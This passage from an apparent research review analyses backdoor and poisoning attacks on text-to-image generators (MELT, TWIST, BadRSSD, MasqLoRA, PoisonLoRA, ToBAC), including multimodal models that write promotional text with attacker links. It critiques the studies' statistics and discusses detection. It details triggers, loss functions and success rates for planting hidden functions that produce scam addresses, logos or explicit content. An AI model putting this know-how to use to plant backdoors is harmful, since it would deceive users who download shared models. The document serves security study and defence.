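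These intervals are probably too narrow, because the 50 pictures for one scene all come from the same trained encoders. That makes the experiment closer to five training runs than to 250 independent trials. The exact number of pictures is also uncertain, because a rate of 97.8% doesn't correspond to a whole number of pictures out of 250, and some percentages in the appendix fit 52 pictures better than 50.

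ChatGPT wrote the test prompts for objects and actions, but the paper does not report how many. If there were 50 for each of the three actions, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure would run from 69% to 82%.

The success criterion for objects is also lenient. The classifier checks whether the new object is in the picture but not whether the dog is gone, so a picture of a dog next to a cup would count as a success.

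### Why actions stop at 76%

Poisoning T5-XXL in addition to the CLIP encoders did not raise the attack success rate for actions. Chen and colleagues suggest that text vectors only partly determine an action, and that the rest depends on how the diffusion model arranges the picture.

Their CLIP scores support this. With all three encoders poisoned, the triggered pictures scored 23.19 against the target prompt, and the clean model's reference score is 23.18. That reference presumably comes from pictures the clean model made from the target prompt itself. If so, the backdoor may work about as well as it can, and the remaining failures come from the generator or from BLIP, the vision-language model that judged the pictures. Other tests show that even clean models often draw relations between objects incorrectly. Esser and colleagues found that a 2-billion-parameter version of their model drew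 a single requested object for 98% of prompts, but put two objects in the requested positions for only 34%.

The test lacks a simple control, which is to give the clean model the prompt "a boy kissing a dog" and count how often BLIP recognises a kiss. If BLIP does so in about 76% of the pictures, the backdoor scores as high as the test allows.

### What each encoder contributes

The way Stable Diffusion 3 combines its encoders may explain why backdooring CLIP-G can do more than backdooring CLIP-L. For each text position, the model joins 768 numbers from CLIP-L and 1,280 from CLIP-G into one vector, and it builds the pooled vector in the same proportions. CLIP-G therefore supplies 62.5% of the CLIP numbers in both. T5-XXL has its own text positions and contributes nothing to the pooled vector.

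The two CLIP encoders together determine the entire pooled vector, which affects every part of the picture. This is consistent with the finding that changing the style required backdooring both encoders. But the encoders also supply token vectors, so the experiment can't show whether the style change came through the pooled vector or the token vectors.

A poisoned CLIP-G can change an object even when two clean encoders still encode the original prompt, and the model's training may explain why. Esser and colleagues switched off each encoder independently in about 46% of the training examples. This left the model without any prompt about 10% of the time, to provide the unprompted training that guidance requires, and it also allowed the model to work without some of its encoders. At that rate, CLIP-G was the only active encoder in about 12% of the examples, so the model learned to draw from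 CLIP-G alone. But all active encoders received the same caption, so the model was never trained on which one to follow when they conflict.

Esser and colleagues also found that T5-XXL matters little for simple prompts. When they removed it, human raters preferred the reduced model's pictures in 46% of comparisons for agreement with the prompt and 50% for aesthetic quality, where 50% means no difference. For written text in pictures, the figure fell to 38%. A clean T5-XXL should therefore offer little protection against an attack that changes an object in a short prompt. It may offer more when the attacker wants to replace a whole scene, because its vectors still encode every part of the original scene.

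*Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025), which did not involve backdoors, reports that attention to CLIP tokens concentrates on specific regions of the picture. Attention to T5 tokens is more spread out and sometimes extends to related things, such as from a blue sky to the sea. The CLIP pattern fits CLIP-G's success with objects.

The other study, *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026), tested whether the text tokens inside Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reveal that a requested object is missing from the picture. Classifiers could detect the omission from the T5 tokens, most accurately midway through denoising, but hardly at all from the CLIP tokens. The two studies' results differ but are compatible if CLIP tokens help determine which object the model draws, while T5 tokens mainly reflect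 what it has drawn so far. No experiment has tested this explanation.

### The position of the trigger

Some targets may also have needed fewer encoders because of where Chen and colleagues put the Cyrillic letter, which varied by target. For objects it was in "dog", and for actions it was in "pointing", so the trigger misspelt the word that the backdoor was meant to replace. The clean encoders may not have recognised the misspelt word, in which case their output hardly conflicted with that of the poisoned encoder.

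In the whole-prompt test, the letter was in a randomly chosen word, and the clean encoders could still process the rest of the caption, which gave them much more information that contradicted the target. The number of encoders an attacker needs could depend on this difference as well as on the kind of target.

Backdooring CLIP-G alone might be less effective if the attacker used a separate trigger and left "dog" correctly spelt. Testing this would show more clearly how much protection a clean encoder provides.

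### Backdoors in small adapters

Training all three encoders changes 5,584 million parameters, about 85% of them in T5-XXL. Chen and colleagues' method MELT (Multi-Encoder Lightweight aTtacks) freezes these weights and trains LoRA adapters in the attention and feed-forward layers. It uses the same losses and attacks only the smallest set of encoders needed.

| Target | Encoders with adapters | Parameters trained without adapters | Parameters trained with MELT | ASR with MELT | FID with MELT |
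|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | All three | 5,584 million | 11.4 million | 99% | 25.01 |
| Object | CLIP-G | 695 million | 6.3 million | 99% | 24.78 |
| Style | CLIP-L, CLIP-G | 818 million | 8.1 million | 100% | 24.29 |
| Action | CLIP-L, CLIP-G | 818 million | 8.1 million | 77% | 24.54 |

MELT's attack success rate differs from that of full training by at most 1.2 percentage points, which is too little to show that either method is better. For whole prompts, MELT damages clean pictures less, with an FID of 25.01 compared with 25.99 for full training.

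The differences in the table imply that T5-XXL's adapters have about 3.3 million parameters, roughly half as many as CLIP-G's, although T5-XXL is seven times as large. Backdooring a larger encoder therefore does not require a proportionally larger change.

An adapter file for all three encoders would take up about 23 MB at two bytes per number, compared with 11 GB for the full encoders, so it would be easy to share. Adapters save less memory during training than the parameter counts suggest, because the attacker still has to run the frozen encoders. Esser and colleagues found that T5-XXL needed 19 GB of memory just to load, while CLIP-G needed 2.8 GB. An attacker who only wants to replace an object can avoid T5-XXL altogether, which probably saves more memory than using adapters. Chen and colleagues do not report memory use or training time.

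They also tested MELT on two U-Net models, with one target of each kind except actions. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the ASR was 98% for the whole prompt, 100% for the object and 97% for the style. On SDXL, the corresponding rates were 94%, 100% and 100%.

SDXL has the same kinds of CLIP encoder as Stable Diffusion 3 but no T5-XXL. When Chen and colleagues fully trained both CLIP encoders, whole-prompt replacement worked in 90% of cases on SDXL and 70% on Stable Diffusion 3. The clean T5-XXL may partly counteract the poisoned encoders, which would explain the difference. The comparison is rough because the denoisers also differ, and because the SDXL figure comes from one target while the Stable Diffusion 3 figure is an average over five.

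### TWIST edits one layer

Li and colleagues plant the backdoor by editing a single weight matrix in the text encoder. Their attack, TWIST, adapts a technique for changing individual facts in language models.

Let $x_s$ be the average input to the chosen layer when the trigger appears in various sentences, and let $k$ be a vector of length one in the same direction. In simplified form, the edit is

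$$W'=W+\frac{\delta\,k^\top}{k^\top x_s}.$$

For the trigger $x_s$, the layer's output becomes $Wx_s+\delta$, a shift of $\delta$. For any other input $x$, the shift is $\delta$ times $k^\top x/k^\top x_s$. A word that overlaps with $k$ one tenth as much as the trigger does gets one tenth of the shift, and a word at right angles to $k$ gets none. This is called a rank-one edit because the added matrix is the product of one column and one row.

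The attacker chooses $\delta$ so that the encoder's final output for the trigger is close to the clean encoder's output for the target. A penalty on the size of the edit limits the damage to other prompts. Finding $\delta$ requires some example sentences but no training images or captions.

Unlike EvilEdit, TWIST changes the text vectors before they reach the denoiser, so it can work in front of a U-Net or a transformer.

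Most of the tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5. The edit took 25 seconds and changed 2.36 million parameters. The ASR averaged 91% over four pairs of objects, and the FID rose by 0.37. Editing a middle layer of the encoder worked much better than editing one near the beginning or end.

People download text encoders from strangers. Li and colleagues report that the three most popular ones on Civitai, a site for sharing models, had about 115,000, 64,000 and 18,000 downloads. Users also add their own adapters, which could disrupt a backdoor. In tests with ten adapters from Civitai, TWIST's ASR averaged 88% across five adapters unrelated to the target and 64% across five dog-themed ones. One dog-themed adapter reduced the ASR to zero.

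### FLUX.1 with only T5 altered

Li and colleagues tested one trigger-target pair on FLUX.1, with "dog" as the trigger and a cat as the target. They edited T5 and left CLIP-L and the transformer unchanged. The attack success rate was 95%.

The FLUX.1 figure may be slightly too high. In the same table, this pair's ASR on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 100%, but a more detailed table in the appendix lists it as 93%. The two tables are probably based on different sets of pictures. If the FLUX.1 test used 500 pictures, as the main tests did, the 95% confidence interval for its result would be 93% to 97%. That interval would reflect only random variation between pictures for this one pair, and results for other pairs could differ considerably.

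In FLUX.1, T5 supplies all the token vectors, and CLIP-L supplies only the pooled vector. The pooled vector therefore still came from a prompt about a dog, but it prevented the change in at most about 5% of pictures. This suggests the token vectors largely determine which object FLUX.1 draws.

In Stable Diffusion 3, by contrast, a backdoored CLIP-G could replace the dog while T5-XXL remained clean. T5 therefore does not always determine the result, and much depends on how the generator combines its encoders. But the two attacks also used different triggers. Li and colleagues used the correctly spelt word "dog", which CLIP-L would have recognised, while Chen and colleagues replaced its "o" with a Cyrillic letter.

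Because the trigger is an ordinary word, the FLUX.1 result is also closer to an obvious fault than to a hidden backdoor. Li and colleagues tested a rare character, "ô", as the trigger on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the attack success rate was 95.4%, but they did not report such a test on FLUX.1.

The edit damaged clean pictures more on FLUX.1 than on the other models. The FID rose by 3.27, from 29.48 to 32.75, compared with rises of 0.64 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.30 on SDXL for the same pair. Li and colleagues call this a moderate loss of quality and leave improving it to future work. A better choice of layer might help, since they searched for the best layer on CLIP, which is built and trained differently from T5.

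A user who suspects either backdoor can replace the encoder with a clean copy, as with the attack in *Rickrolling the Artist*. This is particularly easy for Stable Diffusion 3 because its denoiser was trained with frozen encoders whose original versions are public.

### Damage to prompts without the trigger

Both studies judge clean quality mainly by FID on everyday captions. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, argue that such averages hide damage to prompts close in meaning to the target, because few everyday captions are about subjects like black-and-white photography.

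One experiment used the method of *Rickrolling the Artist* to backdoor the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, with black-and-white photography as the target. The backdoored model failed on some requests for that style that didn't contain the trigger. For example, the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" could produce a colour picture.

Chen and Zhu measure the change inside the encoder with a drift score,

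$$\mathrm{SDS}(x)=1-\cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),f_{\text{backdoored}}(x)\big),$$

where $f$ stands for the encoder's output for prompt $x$. A score of zero means that the direction of the vector has not changed. They compared 120 prompts related to the target with 120 neutral ones. The average drift was 9.4 times as large for prompts about black-and-white pictures as for neutral prompts. It was 3.2 times as large when the target was a blurred style and 1.5 times as large when it was a dog.

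The likely cause is a conflict between the losses for backdoor and clean behaviour. The target's vector hardly moves, but the vectors around it do. For styles, they move mostly along a few directions that many prompts share, so one backdoor can affect a group of those prompts.

For the black-and-white target, the pictures also matched related prompts less closely. In the worst cases, CLIP similarity fell by 0.10, about a third, and the difference from neutral prompts was statistically significant ($p<0.001$).

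There was no significant effect for the dog target ($p=0.83$). Chen and Zhu still describe severe failures among the worst-affected prompts, but their numbers hardly support this. At the 5% mark, the loss was 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for unrelated prompts, and at the 1% mark the unrelated prompts did slightly worse. There is therefore good evidence of this kind of damage for one style, but little for objects.

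Chen and Zhu did not test Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.1. The risk is plausible for Stable Diffusion 3, since Chen and colleagues used a black-and-white photo as one of their style targets and trained the encoders with the same losses. They report an FID of about 24.3 for MELT's style attacks, but FID doesn't measure whether the model still produces black-and-white photographs on request. The clean T5-XXL might compensate for drift in the CLIP encoders, but no one has tested this.

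MELT's adapters may not prevent the problem either. They restrict training to low-rank changes, but the drift Chen and Zhu found for styles was concentrated in a few directions, so a small adapter could still cause it. Chen and Zhu found much less damage when they trained only the encoder's vector for a single new word.

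## Can the diffusion transformer itself, or an adapter for it, be backdoored?

Installing a clean text encoder does not remove a backdoor from the denoising transformer. The most detailed experiments on backdooring such a transformer used models that take no text. Researchers have also hidden backdoors in adapters for text-to-image denoisers, but the two main studies used only U-Nets.

### BadRSSD attacks a model without prompts

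Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked self-supervised diffusion models in *BadRSSD*. These models learn to denoise pictures without captions or labels. They produce both pictures and representations, which are internal vectors that other software can use, for example to classify images. Wang and colleagues built their own version, RSSD, on an earlier design called l-DAE.

RSSD cuts each picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each with 768 numbers across three colour channels. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which patches differ most, and RSSD keeps each patch's position along the first 48. It adds noise to these 48 numbers, converts them back into a noisy picture and compresses that picture into a latent. A diffusion transformer (DiT) then predicts the clean latent. An added dispersion loss pushes the representations of different pictures apart.

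The trigger is a small patch in the bottom right corner of the input picture, and the target is a fixed image, such as a cartoon girl. For a triggered picture, the attack shifts the 48 numbers of each patch, $z_P$, onto those of the target, $z_T$:

$$z_A=z_P+(z_T-z_P)=z_T.$$

The loss is conditional, which means that it depends on the kind of picture. Clean pictures keep RSSD's ordinary loss. For poisoned ones, the attacker uses

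$$L=\alpha_1L_{\text{align}}+\alpha_2L_{\text{image}}+\alpha_3L_{\text{disp}}.$$

The first term keeps the triggered picture's 48 numbers close to the target's, both at the start and as noise is added. The second penalises pixel differences between the model's output and the target. The third is the dispersion loss again, meant to stop triggered pictures from standing out as a group.

With DiT-L/2 as the denoiser and 5% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 86.8% to 94.7% across five combinations of training and test data. Clean pictures got only slightly worse. On celebrity portraits, the FID rose from 37.9 for the clean model to 41.5 with half of the data poisoned.

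The attack success rate depended on the sampler, as it did for the older noise-triggered attacks. In a separate comparison, it was 92% with the 1,000-step DDPM sampler and 72% with DDIM.

### What the alignment step does to the result

After the alignment, none of the triggered picture remains. The transformer receives a noisy version of the target and returns the target, as any good denoiser would.

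This matters more because triggered inputs also go through the alignment at inference, according to the supplement to *BadRSSD*. If the alignment happened only during training, the finished model would have to recognise the patch by itself. With alignment at inference, the attacker would have to control the software around the model as well as its weights, and that software would have to contain the target. A clean model might also return the target under these conditions. Without a control experiment to check this, it is hard to tell how much of the ASR comes from a backdoor in the transformer.

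As printed, $L_{\text{align}}$ could not train the transformer, because it compares numbers that the alignment has already made equal and doesn't involve the transformer's output. Yet the ASR fell from 94.7% to 62.2% when Wang and colleagues removed this term, so their code probably differs from the printed formulas.

The comparison attacks may be better evidence. Wang and colleagues also ran BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, two attacks from the U-Net era, on DiT-L/2. With 5% of the data poisoned, these reached an ASR of 71% and 73%, and BadDiffusion reached 93% with half of the data poisoned. The original versions of these attacks don't align their inputs. If Wang and colleagues used those versions, the results show that a transformer denoiser can learn a backdoor from methods not designed for it.

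### Four transformers and no convolutional U-Net

Wang and colleagues repeated their attack on four denoisers. They measured FID on clean pictures and the mean squared error (MSE) between triggered outputs and the target. Lower values are better for the attacker. They give exact values for two of the denoisers and show the others only in a chart.

| Denoiser | Layout, as the supplement describes it | FID | MSE |
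|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-L/2 | 24 transformer blocks at one resolution | Chart only | Chart only |
| DiT-XL/2 | 28 wider blocks at one resolution | 35.12 | 0.1127 |
| U-ViT | Transformer blocks in a U shape, with skip connections | 36.28 | 0.1179 |
| Swin-UNet | U shape, with attention inside small shifting windows | Chart only | Chart only |

Both measures improved with longer training on all four models. DiT-XL/2 did best and U-ViT came a close second, so the attack doesn't depend on a constant resolution or on a U shape. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical pixel error is about 0.34 for both models, so neither copies the target very closely.

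This comparison cannot show whether transformers are easier or harder to backdoor than the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5, because none of the four models is a convolutional U-Net. The two U-shaped models have its layout but use transformer blocks. The four models also differ in size, and Wang and colleagues adjusted the patch size and the layer for the dispersion loss to suit each one. They don't report an ASR for each architecture.

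RSSD differs even more from a text-to-image generator. It has no prompt or text encoder, so the experiment provides no evidence about joint attention or triggers made of words. It takes a finished picture as input and reconstructs it at 256 × 256 pixels or less. Someone who types a prompt into FLUX.1 never supplies such a picture, and FLUX.1 has no step in which an attacker could align one.

### An adapter with a second function

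Adapters are a more practical way to backdoor a text-to-image model, because people already share them widely. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a case study reporting that the sharing site Civitai trained about 868,000 LoRA adapters a month.

People install an adapter for the style or object it offers, so a malicious adapter must deliver that as well as the backdoor. The attacker must fit both functions into a small number of parameters.

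Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, show why this is difficult. In their example, an adapter for drawing a car should still produce the car from the prompt "a photo of a car", but produce a cat from "a photo of a cool car". They first trained an ordinary adapter on correctly labelled cars mixed with cats labelled "cool car". The trigger produced the target only 5.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL.

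Lyu and colleagues blame the similarity of the two phrases. Their text vectors lie close together, and a low-rank correction has trouble sending neighbouring vectors to very different pictures. Their attack, MasqLoRA, therefore moves the vectors apart. It trains adapters for the text encoder and the U-Net together and adds a loss on the trigger's vector:

$$L_{\text{con}}=(1-s_{\text{cat}})^2+(1+s_{\text{car}})^2.$$

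Here $s_{\text{cat}}$ and $s_{\text{car}}$ are the cosine similarities between the trigger's vector and the clean encoder's vectors for "cat" and "car". The first term pulls the trigger towards "cat", and the second pushes it away from "car".

This loss favours a vector well beyond the target's, although Lyu and colleagues say it makes the trigger an exact alias for the target. If "cat" and "car" have a similarity of 0.6, an exact copy of the "cat" vector has a loss of 2.56, while a vector with a similarity of 0.42 to "cat" and −0.47 to "car" has a loss of only about 0.6. The ordinary denoising loss on cat pictures presumably keeps the output recognisable. It gives extra weight to poisoned examples at high noise levels, where the composition takes shape.

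The advertised function still works because the training data include cars with ordinary captions, and the loss on the trigger's vector applies only to poisoned examples. If that loss has too much weight, it also affects "car", and ordinary prompts start to produce cats.

### How well MasqLoRA works

MasqLoRA's ASR was 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL, averaged over three targets with 5,000 pictures each. All the pictures came from the single prompt "a photo of a cool car", so the figures are precise for that prompt, but the trigger may be less reliable in longer ones.

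For the prompt without "cool", the malicious adapter's CLIP score was 31.42 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 32.01 on SDXL, compared with 32.36 and 32.61 for a clean adapter. Lyu and colleagues also computed the FID between pictures from the malicious and clean adapters, which was 15.97 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 15.79 on SDXL. The failed adapters from the first attempt had almost the same values, 15.54 and 15.49, so most of the difference from the clean adapter is probably unrelated to the backdoor.

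The malicious adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 28 million parameters, and the clean one had 11 million. Users are unlikely to find the larger size suspicious, since the seven popular adapters that Chen, He and colleagues examined range from 18 to 144 MB.

In a second test, the adapters provided an art style such as pixel art, and adding "high-quality" to the prompt made them generate unsafe pictures. Across six styles and six kinds of unsafe content, the ASR ranged from 75% to 88%. Many people type "high-quality" in their prompts anyway, so users would soon notice this backdoor.

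People often use several adapters at once. With four malicious adapters loaded together, the attack success rate fell to 91.6% for objects and 65.5% for styles. Images from ordinary prompts also got worse, with the CLIP score in the style test dropping from 30.6 to 23.4.

### PoisonLoRA copies popular adapters

Chen, He and colleagues start from an adapter that people already like and publish a poisoned copy. Their attack, PoisonLoRA, has two versions.

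The first version links an everyday word to an advertisement or a fraudulent web address. The original adapter serves as a teacher, much as the clean U-Net does in BadT2I. On ordinary prompts, the copy learns to predict the same noise as the teacher. It also trains on pictures to which the attacker has added the logo or address. The teacher generates the training pictures, and fewer than 20 are enough.

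The second version hides a function behind a secret password that the attacker could sell. The attacker needs no pictures, only an edit to the adapter's share of the key and value matrices in the U-Net's cross-attention layers. The edit makes the password give the same result as words for sexual or violent content, while a second term in the objective keeps the results for ordinary prompts unchanged. This is similar to EvilEdit and the semantic attack of Chen, Jiang and colleagues, which edit the same matrices in the base model. The adapter edit took 17 seconds, while training a clean adapter took almost five minutes.

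Users also change the strength of an adapter, merge it with others or load it into a different base model, and any of these could break the backdoor. To make the backdoor more likely to survive, each training step in PoisonLoRA moves the adapter's weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the update at that point and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights that still work after small changes.

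Chen, He and colleagues tested four scenarios with five adapters each, on a community version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each of the 20 ASR values comes from 500 pictures. The last column of the table covers normal use and gives the poisoned adapter's CLIP score divided by the original's when the prompt contains the word that activates the adapter's style.

| What the trigger produces | Trigger | Lowest and highest ASR | Average ASR | Relative CLIP score in normal use |
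|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent web address | "sexy" | 86.4–97.8% | 93.4% | 0.99–1.02 |
| Nike logo | "sportswear" | 91.2–96.4% | 92.7% | 0.87–1.03 |
| Sexual content | Password | 84.8–99.2% | 88.9% | 0.97–1.10 |
| Bloody content | Password | 90.0–100% | 97.0% | 0.82–0.92 |

The backdoor rarely appeared by accident. After subtracting the original adapter's rate, the false triggering rate was at most 4% on neutral prompts and at most 6% on prompts with the activating word. But the claim that the adapters still work as advertised is weaker for bloody content, where agreement with the prompt fell by 8% to 18% in normal use.

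The Nike figures should also be compared with a baseline, because the base model draws a Nike logo for "sportswear" in 13.8% of pictures without any adapter. With clean adapters, the rate was 4.4% to 11%. Six rival attacks in the same scenario reached 3.2% to 7.4%, so they apparently had no effect.

In blind comparisons of pictures made on Civitai, people preferred the poisoned adapter's pictures to the original's 40% to 60% of the time, counting ties as half. The comparisons covered only the web address and the logo because Civitai's rules forbid the other two kinds of content.

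### Merging, sharing and detection

Merging a poisoned adapter with a clean one weakens the backdoor if the clean one has enough weight. When Chen, He and colleagues gave the two equal weight, the web address appeared in 76% of pictures whose prompts contained the trigger but not the poisoned adapter's activating word. Giving the clean adapter one and a half times the weight reduced this to 29%, but it rose to 75% when the prompt also contained the activating word, which people who want the poisoned adapter's style will use.

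In another test, they merged a poisoned adapter with one clean adapter after another, as users might when building on each other's work. After five rounds, the ASR was still 100%, measured on 100 pictures. Someone who publishes a merged adapter could therefore pass on a backdoor without knowing it.

The poisoned adapters passed the upload checks of Civitai and of Liblib, a Chinese sharing site, and worked in both sites' online generators. Chen, He and colleagues kept the adapters private, deleted them afterwards and informed the sites. They also report that harmless imitations of popular adapters got more than 100 downloads within a day, but they did not measure how far a poisoned adapter would spread.

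Inspecting an adapter's weights can help somewhat. PEFTGuard, a detector trained on clean and poisoned adapters, found every poisoned one in its best settings. But its accuracy was 84% on a test set that was half clean, which means it also flagged 32% of the clean adapters. That share rose to 44% for targets it had not seen in training. So many false alarms would make it impractical for a site with hundreds of thousands of mostly harmless adapters.

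Lyu and colleagues suggest comparing how similar "car" and "cool car" are before and after loading an adapter, since MasqLoRA sharply reduces that similarity. The tester has to guess which words to compare. Chen, He and colleagues tried an automatic search for triggers, which ran for over 24 hours on one adapter. It found prompts that produced fragments of the hidden content, but it did not find the trigger itself.

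### Would these adapters work on a transformer?

Chen, He and colleagues report that PoisonLoRA transfers to other base models, all variants of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with an ASR between 83% and 100%. An adapter made for the matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.5's U-Net does not fit FLUX.1, so an attacker would have to train a new one.

Some of the methods should carry over to that training. PoisonLoRA's first version compares only the outputs of two models, which for a rectified-flow transformer would be velocities instead of noise. MasqLoRA's loss on the trigger's vector acts on the text encoder, where Chen and colleagues' MELT attack has already used small adapters to backdoor Stable Diffusion 3. FLUX.1 could be harder for MasqLoRA to backdoor because its two encoders supply different kinds of text information.

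In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, the password version would face the same obstacle as EvilEdit, because joint attention changes the text vectors from block to block.

### How many attacks on transformer weights exist?

A limited search of arXiv, judged by titles and excerpts, found no attack designed to alter the denoiser weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX, PixArt or a newer open text-to-image transformer. It also found none that put a backdoored adapter into one of these denoisers. The search did not cover the wider web, so such attacks may exist elsewhere.

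This lack of evidence does not show that these models resist backdoors, and the evidence that does exist suggests they can be vulnerable. BadDiffusion seems to work on a diffusion transformer that takes no text input, and FlowHijack works on a flow-based robot-control model. An and colleagues report that the robot-control model's success on ordinary tasks typically fell by less than 3.5 percentage points.

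Two attacks with a broader aim, Silent Branding and the ten-image attack of Dai and colleagues, were tested on FLUX among other models. Silent Branding used no trigger on FLUX. The ten-image attack is the only known case of a text-triggered backdoor planted by training a diffusion transformer. The search found no comparable experiment on Stable Diffusion 3.5 or PixArt.

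## Are image generators that predict tokens vulnerable as well?

An autoregressive image generator has no denoiser, so many of the attacks described so far do not apply to it, but it can still learn to respond to a trigger. Braun and colleagues planted backdoors in four such models with an attack called ToBAC (Token by Token Backdoor Attack), and they know of no earlier study of backdoors in autoregressive image generation.

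### How a trigger changes the next token

A backdoor in an image generator that predicts tokens changes the probabilities of the next image token when the prompt contains the trigger. Suppose the model is drawing a bus shelter and has reached the poster on its wall. The tokens for a rainbow stripe might have a probability of 1% with an ordinary prompt and 60% with the trigger. Once the model has drawn one stripe, it is likely to draw more even if the trigger has no further effect, because it has learned to continue pictures consistently.

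In a diffusion model, the trigger influences the whole picture at every step, and later steps can still change what earlier ones began. LIQUID produces about 1,000 tokens per picture, one after another, and cannot revise any of them. A few tokens of the attacker's target therefore affect every token after them. Tokens sampled early can also spoil the attack, for example if the target is a flag and the model fills the poster with lettering, leaving no room for it.

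An attacker who controls the training can shape these probabilities directly. ToBAC uses a frozen copy of the clean model as a teacher, much as BadT2I does with noise predictions. The teacher gets a prompt that names the target, such as "a bus shelter with a McDonald's poster", and the model in training gets a prompt with the trigger instead. The main part of the loss is

$$L_{\text{hook}}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(\cdot\mid y,x_{<j})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid v,x_{<j})\big).$$

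Here $p^*$ and $p_\theta$ are the probabilities of the teacher and the trained model, $y$ is the target prompt, $v$ is the prompt with the trigger, and $x_{<j}$ are the image tokens before position $j$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when the two sets are identical. For example, if only two tokens are possible, and the teacher gives them 60% and 40% while the trained model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is 0.75. In half of the cases, both models get the same ordinary prompt, which preserves clean behaviour.

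Ordinary training on poisoned data has a similar effect, because it raises the probability of each token in a poisoned picture when the caption contains the trigger.

### One hundred poisoned pictures in ten thousand

To test data poisoning, Braun and colleagues fine-tuned LIQUID and Janus-Pro on 10,000 captioned pictures, 100 of them poisoned. They made the poisoned pictures by using an image editor to add a symbol to ordinary scenes, such as a flag on a poster. The trigger was either an everyday word in the caption or a Greek omicron in place of each Latin "o". They generated pictures from 1,000 new prompts per trigger and had Google's Gemini 2.5 and human raters look for the symbol. The figures from human raters count only pictures in which the symbol was clearly visible.

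| Trigger | Target | LIQUID, Gemini | LIQUID, people | Janus-Pro, Gemini | Janus-Pro, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek "o" | Rainbow flag | 69.6% | 72.1% | 80.0% | 69.5% |
| Greek "o" | Anarchy symbol | 57.5% | 56.9% | 74.4% | 64.0% |
| Greek "o" | Pear logo | 41.4% | 53.2% | 40.2% | 34.7% |
| "proud" | Rainbow flag | 61.6% | 67.7% | 86.0% | 67.0% |
| "freedom" | Anarchy symbol | 58.5% | 54.8% | 74.6% | 61.3% |
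| "smart" | Pear logo | 34.4% | 40.6% | 40.4% | 38.7% |

The target mattered more than the trigger, and the pear logo was always the hardest to plant. With 1,000 test prompts, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way. Gemini's ratings sometimes differ from people's by much more, up to 19 points on Janus-Pro, and only one person rated each set of pictures. Each attack's results also come from a single training run, so small differences between rows mean little.

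The poisoned models drew the symbol in at most 2% of pictures from clean prompts. Image quality hardly changed. LIQUID had an FID of 9.72 after fine-tuning on clean data alone and between 9.64 and 10.27 after poisoning. For Janus-Pro, the figures were 7.86 and 8.25 to 8.59. But LIQUID got worse at understanding pictures. On POPE, a set of yes/no questions about the objects in a picture, its score fell from 77.3 to between 72.4 and 74.8, while Janus-Pro's stayed about the same. This is probably because LIQUID uses the same weights for drawing and understanding, while Janus-Pro largely separates them.

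As with the garbage trucks, the poisoned share of the captions that contain the trigger may have been far higher than 1%.

With the Greek letter as the trigger and the rainbow flag as the target, controlling the training raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 69.6% to 79.2% on LIQUID but lowered it from 80.0% to 42.8% on Janus-Pro. The version of ToBAC with control of training used no outside pictures, so the model could learn the flag only from its teacher, and an unmodified Janus-Pro draws a recognisable flag only 43.6% of the time when the prompt asks for one. A real attacker could add better pictures, so the lower rate doesn't mean that Janus-Pro resists attackers who control the training.

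Emu3 was harder to poison through data, with an ASR of 17.4% for the flag and 13.2% for the anarchy symbol. When the attacker controlled training, the ASR ranged from 3.8% for McDonald's advertising to 52.8% for smoking. The clean Emu3, which served as the teacher, drew the McDonald's target in only 4.6% of attempts, so the teacher again seems to have limited the attack.

### The generated picture as a second trigger

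LIQUID and Janus-Pro can generate text as well as images, and an image they have just generated becomes part of the context for the text that follows. Braun and colleagues use this to make the image and text support the same message. Their poisoned data contain two kinds of pairs. One trains the model to generate a rainbow flag when the prompt contains "proud", and the other trains it to follow an image of such a flag with a promotional text containing the attacker's web link. The user only needs to enter "proud", because the flag the model generates then triggers the text.

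The table shows how often both the picture and the text contained the target.

| Attacker's access | Trigger | Target | LIQUID | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | "proud" | Rainbow flag | 48.4% | 90.3% |
| Data only | "freedom" | Anarchy symbol | 57.2% | 78.8% |
| Data only | "smart" | Pear logo | 28.3% | 20.3% |
| Training | "proud" | Rainbow flag | 57.8% | 35.0% |
| Training | "cool" | Smoking | 65.1% | 39.4% |
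| Training | "tasty" | McDonald's | 43.3% | 41.1% |

The trigger can be unrelated to the target. When the attacker controlled LIQUID's training, the trigger "pillow" produced smoking scenes with matching text in 66.2% of cases, about as often as "tobacco" (66.8%).

The malicious text appeared more often than the visual target. For "freedom" on LIQUID, Gemini found the anarchy symbol in 59.4% of pictures, but the text appeared in 94.8% of cases. From these figures, the text followed 96% of the pictures with a recognised symbol and 93% of those without one. Braun and colleagues suggest that partial traces of a symbol are enough to trigger the text. Human ratings from the image-only attack fit this explanation. Raters saw the anarchy symbol clearly in 54.8% of LIQUID's pictures and its key features in another 31.2%, and were sure it was absent in only 4.3%.

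A picture can also activate the backdoor without a trigger word. Braun and colleagues gave the poisoned Janus-Pro 300 pictures of anarchy symbols, some from the web and some generated, and it wrote the attacker's text for 84% of them. Someone who uploads an ordinary photograph of graffiti that includes the symbol could therefore activate the backdoor by accident.

### Removing the link through the picture

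The attacker could also try to link the trigger word directly to the text. Braun and colleagues tested this with the trigger "proud", and also tried teaching the model to write the text after arbitrary pictures. The percentages in brackets show how often clean prompts falsely triggered the backdoor.

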